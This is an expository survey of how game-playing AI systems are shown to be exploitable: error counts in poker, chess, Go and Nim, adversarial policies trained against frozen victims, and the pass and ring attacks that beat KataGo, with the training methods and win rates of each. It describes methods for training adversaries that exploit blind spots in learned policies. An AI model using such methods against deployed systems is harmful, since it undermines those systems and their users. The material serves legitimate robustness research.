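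Giving an attacker more options doesn't always help. Against the 2013 version of Hyperborean, local best response won 5,062 milliblinds a hand when it waited until the third round to bet. It won only 619 when it could use the same bet sizes from the start, because it bet too much before it had enough information about the program's hand. A failed attack may therefore be due to the attacker's poor choice of method.

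### Learned players in small hidden-information games

The poker programs described so far stored their policies as large tables. Researchers can also measure the exact exploitability of neural networks, but only in much smaller games, such as Leduc poker, which has six cards, two rounds of betting and 288 decision points. Timbers and colleagues trained a network on Leduc poker for 100,000 games with a standard reinforcement-learning method, which strengthens choices that lead to good results. The best response won an average of 2.39 chips a hand from the network and 2.37 from a player that chose its moves at random.

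The network lost only 0.72 chips a hand to a nearly unexploitable opponent, which again made it look much safer than it was. Timbers and colleagues had no reason to expect a strong player, because this training method isn't known to produce low exploitability when information is hidden. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* notes that AlphaZero-style search has the same problem and cannot minimise exploitability in games such as poker. Unlike in chess, a poker player must stay unpredictable by bluffing in the right proportions.

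In small games, researchers can also measure how much of a weakness a learning opponent can find through play. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a network that uses the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc poker it won about 1 big blind a hand from a set of deliberately flawed players, twice as much as an earlier design without that record. In Kuhn poker, an even simpler game with three cards, its winnings against unfamiliar opponents barely seemed to improve during training, but they rose steadily as a share of what the exact best response would win from each opponent. These opponents had obvious habits, so the result is only weak evidence of how quickly a learner would find a flaw in a strong player.

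### Chess endings with known answers

Chess and Go have no hidden information, so researchers can check a program's moves directly wherever they know the result of perfect play. Chess endgame tablebases contain that result for every position with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's design. The test covered every non-trivial type of ending with three or four pieces, kings included, and used only won and drawn positions in which a wrong move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it threw away a win or a draw, so a slower win counted as correct.

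Across the nine types of ending, this gave about 20.7 million positions. Haque and colleagues compared a strong network with one from very early in training, both with and without search. The totals for all nine are:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 playouts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With search, the strong network made no mistakes in three-piece endings and about one mistake per 29,000 positions overall. Training and search each removed most of the errors.

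The remaining errors were more frequent in rare kinds of position. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws, and the strong network without search made errors in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. It also made more errors in positions whose distance from checkmate was uncommon. This suggests that the network learns rare situations least well, though Haque and colleagues did not count how often each kind appeared in training.

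Search occasionally made Leela's play worse. In one position with a king and pawn on each side, the policy network gave slightly more weight to the winning pawn move, but the value network overrated a king move that only draws. Leela chose the king move at every search setting up to 1,600 playouts and switched permanently to the pawn move only after 2,700. Deeper search eventually corrected all the errors that Haque and colleagues examined in detail, but *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that some five-piece endings are far beyond even the strongest network with deep search.

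Error rates for single moves also understate what a determined opponent can do over a whole ending. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) examines small networks with hand-derived weights that try to checkmate a lone king. With a king and rook, the network won 62% of games against one search program but could force mate against every possible defence from only 9% of positions. With a king and queen, the figures were 54% and 29%. These networks are much weaker than Leela, but they show how far a result against one capable defender can be from the worst case.

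### KataGo against an exact solver

Husna and Müller ran a similar test on KataGo, using Go endgames in which safe stones divide the board into separate local battles. A solver can analyse each battle exactly and combine the results. Their hardest set was 22 problems from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book on the mathematics of Go. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play.

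KataGo, using a strong network and 100 visits, found a winning move 74% of the time. This setup is more than enough for superhuman play in ordinary games. Husna and Müller also had KataGo play the solver with 500 visits, starting from positions in perfectly played games. It kept the win in 90.8% of these matches and in all of a second, easier set.

More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the search limit from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, the search was spending almost all its effort on a losing move after 25,600 visits. KataGo often preferred a simple capture to a move elsewhere that was worth slightly more. An opponent could profit from these mistakes only in a game that was still extremely close at the end.

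Strong programs have fallen short of expectations in other solved games too. John Romein and Henri Bal solved Awari, a traditional African seed-sowing game, in 2002. Their solution showed that the two best programs, which experts had assumed were almost perfect, had chosen a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

### Nim, where perfect play is a short rule

Learned systems might make mistakes in chess and Go simply because those games are complicated. Nim is a useful test of this explanation because a few lines of code can play it perfectly. The game starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

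A perfect player can choose moves by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, some move makes them all even, and that move wins. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single 1, so the winning move reduces the heap of 3 to 1, which gives 001, 100 and 101.

Zhou and Riis (*Impartial Games*, 2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. The programs learned to play well on small boards, but learning deteriorated sharply as the boards grew. The difficulty is parity (whether a count is odd or even). Removing one counter from any heap can turn a win into a loss, so positions that look almost identical can need opposite evaluations. A network that generalises from similar positions therefore learns little from them, and a rule that is right about most of the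 heaps may be no better than guessing.

Search can compensate near the end of the game, but on a large board it has to rely on the network's evaluations. Zhou and Riis also built a chess position that imitates a variant of Nim. White had a forced win, but Leela's policy network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4% before any search. The result shows that a short, exact rule for perfect play can be harder for these programs to learn than superhuman chess. It doesn't show how often an opponent could bring about such a position, and most chess positions don't depend on parity in this way.

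### From error rates to full games

These tests count mistakes exactly, but the error rates don't directly apply to full chess or Go. Four-piece endings are among the simplest positions in chess, so Leela's error rate in them is probably lower than in the middle of a game. The Berlekamp and Wolfe problems are unusually hard, so KataGo's failures there probably overstate its error rate in ordinary endgames. Nobody has the answers needed to check a representative sample of positions from either full game.

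Even a reliable average wouldn't show how exploitable a program is, because an opponent chooses which positions to aim for. Suppose a chess program always gives the same reply in the same position, and its opponent has 30 legal moves each turn. Four moves by the opponent can then lead to as many as 810,000 positions. If the program erred at random in one position in 29,000, it would make a mistake in about 28 of those 810,000.

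Most of those positions would be useless to the opponent, who would have to play terrible moves to reach them. Real mistakes also cluster in particular kinds of position, which could make them easier to avoid or easier to exploit repeatedly. The rate alone can't distinguish these cases. In full-sized chess and Go, where no one can calculate the best response, the direct way to show that a program is exploitable is to produce an opponent that beats it.

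## Training an opponent to beat one fixed program

An attacker can make the search for a winning opponent much easier by copying the program, switching off the copy's training and playing against it as often as necessary. This frozen copy, called the victim, chooses its reply to any position with the same probabilities every time. The attacker can therefore treat those replies as part of the rules, which turns the two-player game into a one-player problem.

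### Why a frozen opponent is easier to beat

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set this out formally. Let $T(s,a,b)$ be the state that follows when the adversary takes action $a$ and the victim takes action $b$ in state $s$. If the victim follows a fixed policy $\pi_v$, the adversary faces a new game with

$$T_\alpha(s,a) = T(s,a,b), \qquad b \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s).$$

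Only the adversary makes decisions in this game, and the victim's action $b$ works like the roll of a loaded die. Finding the best response to the victim is therefore the kind of problem reinforcement learning is designed to solve.

A frozen victim stays the same throughout training, whereas in self-play the opponent changes whenever the program does, so training can cycle through the same strategies. The adversary also needs good moves only in the positions it can reach against this victim. In the game with 21 counters, a perfect player must know the winning move from 16 pile sizes. An adversary that moves second against the player with three habits faces only five piles (20, 15, 11, 7 and 3), and it wins every game if it knows the correct move for each.

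Freezing the program is also realistic, because developers usually release programs with fixed weights. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults.

Such a search, like local best response in poker, gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist. If the adversary plays each side equally often and wins fewer than half its games, the bound is negative and therefore not useful, since exploitability can't be negative.

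### Winning without standing up

Early attacks on learned policies altered the program's input. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), for example, made small changes to the images programs received while playing four Atari games. A real opponent can rarely do that, so Gleave and colleagues let their adversary influence the victim only by moving its own body in the game.

The games were contests between simulated robots. The victims came from earlier research and had trained by self-play, against older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and received a reward only at the end of a contest. Training an adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

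In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker beat the runner 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time, although it never stood up or tried to block. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value. The runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had been winning mostly by influencing what the runner observed rather than by physically obstructing it.

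The adversary had found particular postures that made the runner fall. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the falls, because a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of its contests, though the runner had presumably seen little like it in training.

The method worked less well in sumo, where a player that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it. But the adversary won only 62% and 45% of contests against the other two, less often than the best ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when both players had four-legged bodies with fewer joints. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers they observe. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) qualifies this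 by reporting the same weakness in simple settings where the policy observed the full state through only a few numbers.

This definition of success depends on the game being zero-sum. In a cooperative game, an adversary can ruin the shared score just by refusing to help, which shows no flaw in its partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) avoids this problem with a method that excludes pure sabotage. In the cooking game Overcooked, one policy scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner the method found. The policy could cope only with a partner that moved around it clockwise.

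None of the robots was superhuman, and Wang and colleagues point out that a small change in a robot's movements can make it lose. A Go program chooses separate moves and can look ahead before each one, so it was not obvious that the same approach would work.

### Learned best responses in poker and Go

Timbers and colleagues combined the one-player idea with AlphaZero's tree search. Their adversary has its own policy and value network and searches before each move. The search chooses the adversary's moves in the usual way but uses the victim's policy to choose the victim's moves. In poker, each pass through the tree first draws the victim's hidden cards at random, with exact probabilities calculated from the victim's policy and its actions so far. Chess and Go have no hidden information, so the search skips this step. The adversary's network learns from the searches and the game results.

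Timbers and colleagues first tested the method in games small enough to calculate the true best response. Against a random player in Leduc poker, the adversary it trained won 98% of what the best response would win. They also used the same regret-based method as Cepheus to partly train opponents for seven small card and pursuit games. Against these opponents, the adversary achieved between 94.9% and 99.9% of the best response's value.

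The adversary's speed of learning also distinguished two policies that were almost equally exploitable. In Leduc poker, a policy from seven passes of the regret-based method had an exploitability of 1.01, compared with 1 for a player that always folded. The adversary took longer to exploit the regret-based policy, as one would expect, because that policy depends on the cards.

The bound can be far too low in a large game. The adversary won 1,259 milliblinds a hand from a reconstruction of the no-limit poker program Slumbot. Local best response, the cruder poker method, had won as much as 4,020 milliblinds a hand from the original when it waited until the third betting round to bet. The reconstruction may differ slightly from the original, but the learned adversary probably found less than a third of the known weakness.

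Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero-style Go programs that differed in how their value networks learned. The stronger program won about 77% of the games between them. When both used 800 visits a move, the adversary won about 40% of its games against the stronger program and 20% against the weaker one. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the stronger program was more exploitable. The results suggest that it was easier for this adversary to beat, but neither win rate exceeds half, so neither establishes a positive lower bound on exploitability.

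This changed when the adversary was trained on a curriculum, a series of progressively harder opponents. It started against AlphaZero with a single visit, then carried its network over to opponents with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 visits. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the published graph, give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against it with 800 visits. They estimate that the 800-visit program was between the level of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman. The program was private and had never played a human, so they based this estimate on chains of comparisons with other programs.

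In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different Go program, Timbers and colleagues found that their adversary kept playing until the board was nearly full, and the victim then passed and lost on the automatic count. Human players would have removed the adversary's dead stones and given the victim the win. The victim's policy network gave passing a very low probability, so the search hardly examined it until late in the game. When the search did examine passing, the value network wrongly rated it as a certain win. The loss was real under the rules in use, but it was little evidence of how well the program played for territory.

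### How Wang and colleagues trained an adversary

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo with a similar design. They assumed gray-box access, meaning the attacker can give the victim's network any position and read its output but can't see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program could have this much access. In Gleave and colleagues' earlier work, the attacker saw only the victim's actions.

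The training procedure, victim-play, reuses most of KataGo's self-play method, but every training game is between the adversary and the frozen victim. The adversary learns only from positions where it is to move, because learning from the victim's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's network starts with random weights. Gray-box access rules out copying KataGo's weights, and a random start also encourages the adversary to explore instead of becoming a slightly stronger KataGo. But an untrained adversary loses almost every game to KataGo, so it learns very little from wins and losses at first. KataGo's training method helps by also training the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point on the board, which the adversary can learn even from games it loses.

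The curriculum gives the adversary opponents it can beat early in training. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved throughout its training. In the longer of two curricula, the adversary first played an early checkpoint that used no search, and moved to the next one whenever it won more than half its games. After 11 checkpoints it had reached the strongest network. Wang and colleagues then gave the victim 2 visits a move, then 4, and so on up to 131,072, and raised the win rate required for promotion to 75%.

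Generating games against a victim that searches deeply takes a lot of computation. Training the adversary on this curriculum took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and used roughly a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

### Searching with the victim's own moves

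Ordinary tree search predicts the opponent's replies with the searching program's own network, so it would not suit this adversary. The method makes sense in self-play, where both players share a network, but against a different program it would miss any move that works only because the victim will answer it badly.

Suppose that a trap gives the adversary a 95% chance of winning if the victim falls into it and 5% if the victim answers correctly, and that a safe move gives 30%. A search that expects the correct answer values the trap at 5% and plays safe. If the victim's policy network gives the wrong answer a probability of 90%, the trap is actually worth

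$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86.$$

Adversarial tree search makes this calculation possible by using the victim's own network to predict its replies. Wang and colleagues tested several versions, which differ mainly in how accurately they predict those replies.

The sample version draws each reply at random from the victim's policy network. This takes little computation, only one evaluation of the network per reply, and closely matches a victim that plays without search. But a victim that searches may find the correct answer to the trap. If search raises the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 80%, the trap is worth only 23% and the safe move is better, but the sample version still values the trap at 86%. A slightly more accurate variant averages the network's output over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does, but takes up to eight times as much computation to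 simulate the victim.

The recursive version runs a complete search for the victim each time the victim has to move in the adversary's tree. If this search uses the real victim's settings, it models the victim as well as possible, although the simulated and real victims can still choose different moves because the search involves chance. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so an adversary with 600 visits, facing a victim with 4,096, would need about 2.5 million evaluations for a single move. Wang and colleagues therefore used the sample version for training.

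Simulating only part of the victim's search can still help. Wang and colleagues examined five winning positions that the adversary, using predictions that took less computation, had gone on to lose against KataGo with a million visits. The adversary found a winning move in two of the five when it simulated the victim with 10 visits, in three with 100 visits, and in all five with 100,000. The 100-visit simulation adds about 60,000 visits a move, a small fraction of the victim's million. But five hand-picked positions can't give a reliable estimate of the effect on win rates.

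Wang and colleagues also proposed training a copy of KataGo's network to predict the victim's moves in games against the adversary. This would take as little compute to run as the sample version, but copying the network requires access to its weights.

### Telling an exploit from better play

Win rates against KataGo can't show whether an adversary has found a flaw or just plays better Go. Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against human amateurs to look for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo would beat.

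The Elo rating system shows why this works. It assigns each player a single number for strength, and the difference between two players' numbers determines the odds that one beats the other:

$$\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}.$$

If strength were all that mattered, differences in strength would add up, so the odds of winning would multiply. Suppose that an adversary beats KataGo 9 times for every loss and KataGo beats an amateur 999 times for every loss. The adversary would then beat the amateur 8,991 times for every loss. If the amateur beats the adversary in a few casual games, that is strong evidence that strength alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins over KataGo. The adversary must owe those wins to something about KataGo that the amateur doesn't share.

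The comparison with human players may understate how well the adversary can play, because adversarial search needs a model of its opponent, and in games against people the adversary still predicted KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of a human would have changed much, because their adversaries often did badly even against other versions of KataGo. The comparison can also miss exploits, since an adversary that is good at Go in general could still be winning through a specific flaw. It identifies the clearest cases, where the adversary has learned little that would help it beat anyone else.

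### Changing the position instead of playing the game

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for mistakes without training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether the program still chose a good move.

A stone counted as meaningless if adding it changed the estimated chance of winning about as little as a pass would. The estimates came from a strong program running 800 simulations per move. It also received the best move from the original position as a hint, which made the added stones less likely to distort its estimates too. Lan and colleagues placed the stones only inside areas that already belonged to one side, where human players can usually see that they achieve nothing.

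In one example from Lan and colleagues, Black could capture a large white group. After they added two irrelevant stones, KataGo with 50 simulations saved four black stones elsewhere and let the white group escape. The policy network had given the correct move such a low probability that the search hadn't discovered its value. By adding two stones, they could make KataGo at this setting play a losing move in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games they tested. Amateur players judged 90% of the examples they checked to be obvious mistakes.

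Wang and colleagues object that no opponent could exploit these positions as they stand. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and the altered record implies that KataGo has just wasted a turn. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have simpler ways to win, such as making it resign. The level of search also matters. Lan and colleagues regard 50 simulations as enough for superhuman play, but Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's threshold at 64 visits.

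Lan and colleagues object that the first adversary Wang and colleagues published won because the computer rules counted uncaptured dead stones, and that it would have lost under normal human scoring. This objection applies only to that exploit, since victim-play can also find strategies that don't depend on the scoring. The altered positions show that KataGo makes elementary mistakes in positions close to ordinary ones. A winning adversary shows that legal moves from the normal start can lead the program into positions it misplays, which is more useful to an attacker.

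Both approaches can keep finding the same kind of failure. Diversity-based search is designed to prevent this by keeping an archive of different failures and looking for new kinds to add. In 2024, Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues applied the idea to TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play 11-a-side simulated football. Their method, MADRID, generated many match situations and looked for those in which TiZero did much worse than another policy would have. It found a range of tactical errors. Like the altered Go positions, these situations came from the researchers, so the results don't show that an opponent could force them in a normal match.

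According to *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026), self-play searches for the most robust solution rather than every way to beat a given opponent. Victim-play doesn't search for every way either, because its reward depends only on winning. Once one exploit works, the reward gives the adversary little incentive to find another.

### What a failed search leaves open

Small changes to the training procedure can decide whether a search for an exploitable strategy succeeds. With 800 visits, AlphaZero lost 20% or 40% of its games to the adversary trained without a curriculum and 65% to the one trained with it. If Timbers and colleagues had stopped after the first experiment, they would have had no evidence that an opponent could win more than half the games.

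A search can also fail because the adversary never finds a first win to learn from. Timbers and colleagues attribute some of their unsuccessful chess runs to this. The same problem would keep a search from finding a planted weakness. If the hypothetical Go program resigns only after 64 moves that encode a digital signature, the adversary would get no reward for playing 63 of them correctly.

The adversary's starting weights also affect which exploit it finds. Wang and colleagues attacked a modified KataGo that could not pass early, and usually gave the adversary random initial weights. When they started it from an early KataGo checkpoint, it found a different exploit. It set up a seki, a standoff in which whichever player moves first loses stones. The modified KataGo had to move because it wasn't allowed to pass. The original KataGo, which could pass, beat this adversary.

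Gleave and colleagues found a second weakness after training their runner against the first adversary. That adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, but a new adversary learned to trip the runner by lying in its path. Finding one weakness therefore doesn't show how many others exist.

Cost limits how thoroughly researchers can search for exploits. The published Go experiments by Timbers and colleagues each needed roughly 132 of Google's specialised AI chips. In their earlier work on chess and Go, they didn't tune the training settings because of the expense, and they reported the first run in each setting, apart from fixing bugs. Games that need less computing power allow broader comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an exploiter against frozen policies from every method in its comparison, including methods that train against a whole population of opponents. The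 population methods generally made policies harder to exploit, but the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against all of them.

A failed search is more informative if the same method has found known weaknesses that were about as hard to find. Timbers and colleagues could check this in small games, where they knew the exact answer. In Go, researchers could build a flaw into a program and see whether the search finds it, but they would have to guess how closely that flaw resembled the ones that remain after self-play.

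## The attacks that beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues found two ways to beat KataGo. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass when it was behind on the count, a weakness that a simple patch removed. Their second adversary, trained against the patched program, won by capturing enormous groups that a human beginner might have saved. In both cases, KataGo used the strongest of its networks that had a reliable rating at the time.

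### Passing while behind

The first adversary surrounds a small territory in one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, points out that KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win decisively. Instead, KataGo passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. The adversary scores its corner, where KataGo has no stones. KataGo gets nothing for the empty points in its much larger region, because they border the adversary's stones as well as its own.

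This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took about 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its final move, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. KataGo was actually one move from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network misjudged them because they were so unlike the positions in its self-play games.

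An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game it played without search against a program that made random legal moves. With the patch, it stopped losing to that program.

A little search also protects KataGo against this attack. When KataGo used 8 visits a move, the adversary's win rate dropped to 15%, or to 88% if the adversary simulated KataGo's search to predict its replies. At 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% of its games even with this simulation, and at 32 or more the attack no longer worked.

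The patch prevents KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 of its test games against the patched program, which confirms that it had been winning through KataGo's early passes. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. With 2,048 visits each, the patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one.

### Was the first attack a technicality?

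In the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, some Go players objected that KataGo would have won these games under human scoring, which ignores dead stones. One commenter thought KataGo deserved credit for playing as its human users would want instead of following the computer rules literally.

This complaint is partly mistaken. KataGo trains under many sets of rules, and its network receives the current rules as an input. Its training games used the rules in these matches at least as often as any others. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass more readily against people. According to a reply in the discussion, KataGo would not have won the published games under any area-scoring rules it has ever supported, because its large region was not pass-alive.

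Another commenter doubted that the flaw mattered. Positions where an early pass loses may have been so rare in training that the network had little chance to learn about them. The policy network suggests moves for the search to check, and once the search examines both players passing, it finds the loss. This seems a fair assessment of the risk to anyone who uses KataGo normally. The pass attack shows that a network of roughly professional strength can predict an almost certain win when it is about to lose, but the attack doesn't work against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman.

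None of these objections applies to the second attack. It beats the patched program, which can't pass early, and it beats the unpatched program even when KataGo searches far more than it needs to be superhuman. It also wins by capturing stones, which come off the board under both human and computer rules.

### How the ring attack works

The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. *Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, describes a typical game, with analysis by Kellin Pelrine, an expert-level player on the team. The adversary played White against KataGo, which had the patch and used 1,600 visits a move.

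White's moves were poor from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage from that position. On move 20, White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, though the group was dead by ordinary standards. Elsewhere, White mostly played on the second and third lines from the edge and let Black dominate the centre. The team suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it treats some of White's moves there as safe to ignore.

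On move 74, White began using its "dead" stones to encircle Black's stones in the top left. The encirclement took more than 100 moves. By then, Black's stones formed an isolated ring, a group that loops back to connect with itself, with white stones both inside and outside.

A ring in this position can die even though it looks large and solid. White's stones outside cut it off from the rest of Black's stones, and White's stones inside take up the space where Black would otherwise make eyes. Black can save the ring by capturing some of the surrounding stones or the inner group, or by connecting to another black group. If Black does none of these in time, White fills the ring's liberties and captures the whole group.

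Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves, but KataGo played elsewhere. Move 189 made escape impossible, and after another 109 moves White won by 83.5 points.

### Win rates

The fully trained adversary used 600 visits a move. Its results against the strongest KataGo network were:

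| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Ordinary | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Ordinary | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Ordinary | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Ordinary | 50 | 72% |

The attack worked at least as well against the ordinary program as against the patched one, so the patch didn't create the weakness. No equally simple patch is known for the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues could still beat later KataGo networks that had trained on ring positions.

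The last two win rates are less precise because each comes from only 50 games. At ten million visits, the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. KataGo also split these searches across parallel threads, which tends to make it weaker than the same number of visits on a single thread. The larger test used 1,024 threads. Even so, KataGo was far stronger than any human in ordinary play. A ten-million-visit search takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

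The adversary gives up so much of the board to set its trap that it usually either captures the ring or loses heavily. In ten sample games at 4,096 visits in *Cyclic attack*, it won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5. It needs enough room for a ring, and won games only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger.

Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or about six years on one graphics processor. Much of that was unnecessary for beating KataGo at ordinary superhuman settings. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

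A novice on the research team beat the fully trained adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 points with White. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public during a month on the KGS Go server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

### How the adversary arrived at the ring

Wang and colleagues learned of KataGo's weakness with rings only after training the adversary. To see how the adversary's strategy developed, a Go expert on the team examined sample games from successive stages of its training. Early on, it beat only a weak network from near the start of KataGo's training. It won by capturing stones whose liberties the network had misjudged, but the expert found no consistent plan in its play.

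After about 220 million training steps, the adversary regularly beat KataGo's strongest network playing without search. It surrounded a large KataGo group that had few liberties and left many of its own stones in atari nearby. The surrounded group often did not form a ring. KataGo failed to detect that the group was running out of liberties. The strategy almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits of search.

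The adversary began using mainly rings at around 270 million training steps, but it struggled against search until nearly 500 million. By then it had learned to set traps in which KataGo's fatal mistake came several moves before the capture. If the team had stopped training at 300 million steps, the results would have suggested that moderate search was an adequate defence.

As the adversary improved against strong networks, it started to lose more often to the weak network it had trained against first. When far ahead, the weak network tended to play many defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group. The expert doesn't think it understood the danger any better than the strong networks did. Stronger players often consider such defensive moves a waste of time, so KataGo may have become easier to exploit in this way as it learned to play more efficiently.

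### What KataGo misjudges

In most of the games it loses, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until very late, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth first. In one game with 4,096 visits, described in *Game analysis*, the estimate fell from 91% at move 248 to less than 1% at move 250, then rose to more than 99% by move 254. It fell, rose and fell again before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. The adversary's own estimates change much more gradually and are less confident.

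Even when KataGo wins, it shows little sign of detecting the danger. Pelrine examined ten games that KataGo won with 1,600 visits, and each contained a ring or a group one stone short of a ring. In four, the adversary could have captured the group immediately or on its next turn but mistakenly let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, but mostly with moves that would also be normal when finishing a game it was winning easily.

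Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself caused the error by altering several positions so that the ring no longer closed. They changed the colour of one or two stones, or moved a stone by one point. These changes left the best move and the safety of every group the same, and altered the score by at most a point. In two of the pairs of original and altered positions, KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically.

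David Wu, KataGo's developer, reports the same pattern in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He found that the error disappeared when the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, even if the inner group was still completely surrounded. This is good evidence that the error depends on the closed ring and isn't a general weakness in judging surrounded groups.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the error inside the network. They compared its activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) in positions with a complete ring and in almost identical positions without one. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel has one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly between the two kinds of position across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern.

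The same channels stood out when the team compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on ring positions. The difference was weaker when the ring was safe anyway, and it disappeared when both positions contained a broken ring. These channels therefore seem to respond to rings specifically. But the older and newer networks start to differ several layers earlier, so the error may start there and only become obvious at layer 26. The team did not test whether altering these channels would make KataGo play correctly.

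### A possible explanation

Wu suspects that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for ordinary groups but fails for large rings. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information about a point only with information about its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long chain, it has to pass partial totals from stone to stone over many layers. At each stone, it could add that stone's liberties to the total arriving from one side, then pass the new total to the other side.

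Suppose a row of 20 stones has four liberties, each next to a different stone. A stone in the middle receives one liberty total from its left and another from its right. These totals start at the ends of the row, so adding them to the stone's own liberties counts each liberty once.

If the same 20 stones form a ring with four liberties, the totals have no end to start from and keep going round. After 20 steps, a total has gone round once and includes all four liberties. After 40 steps, it has gone round twice and reached eight. Adding the totals from both directions at one stone would then give 16. A group with 16 liberties is rarely in immediate danger, but a surrounded group with four may be about to die.

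To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. That method is more complicated, and Wu thinks training did little to favor it. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one in 1,000 games. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common and small enough for a few layers to cover, so the network learns to handle them.

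Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right, but he acknowledged having no direct confirmation. The altered positions support it only in part, because they would give the same result if rings confused the network for some other reason. Nobody in the discussion had extracted the network's counting method. *Vision transformer* reports that a Go program with a different type of network is also vulnerable, so convolution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The rarity of large rings in self-play could still matter for both types of network.

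### Why more search helps but doesn't solve the problem

The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% to 72% as KataGo's search increased about 2,400-fold, but this doesn't prove that search made KataGo better at evaluating rings. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies without simulating its search, so its predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also form fewer rings when it searches more, without evaluating their safety more accurately.

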